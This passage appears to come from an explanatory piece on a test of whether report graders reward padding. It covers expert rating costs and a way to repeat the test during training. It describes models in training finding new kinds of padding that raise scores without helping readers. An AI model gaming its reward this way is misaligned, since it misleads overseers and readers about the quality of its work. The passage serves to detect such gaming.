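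The human ratings take the most work. Experts in Hwang and colleagues' study took about 16 minutes per report, so rating all five versions of 50 reports once would take nearly 70 hours. Those experts often disagreed, which suggests that each version should have at least two raters. Developers also have to write convincing padding for hundreds of reports, probably with a language model's help.

The main objection to the test is that it covers only the padding its designers thought of, whereas a model in training can discover other kinds. Developers can partly address this by repeating the test during training on passages the model has recently started adding to its reports. The raters would judge whether those passages help the reader, and rescoring the reports without them would show how much they add to the score.
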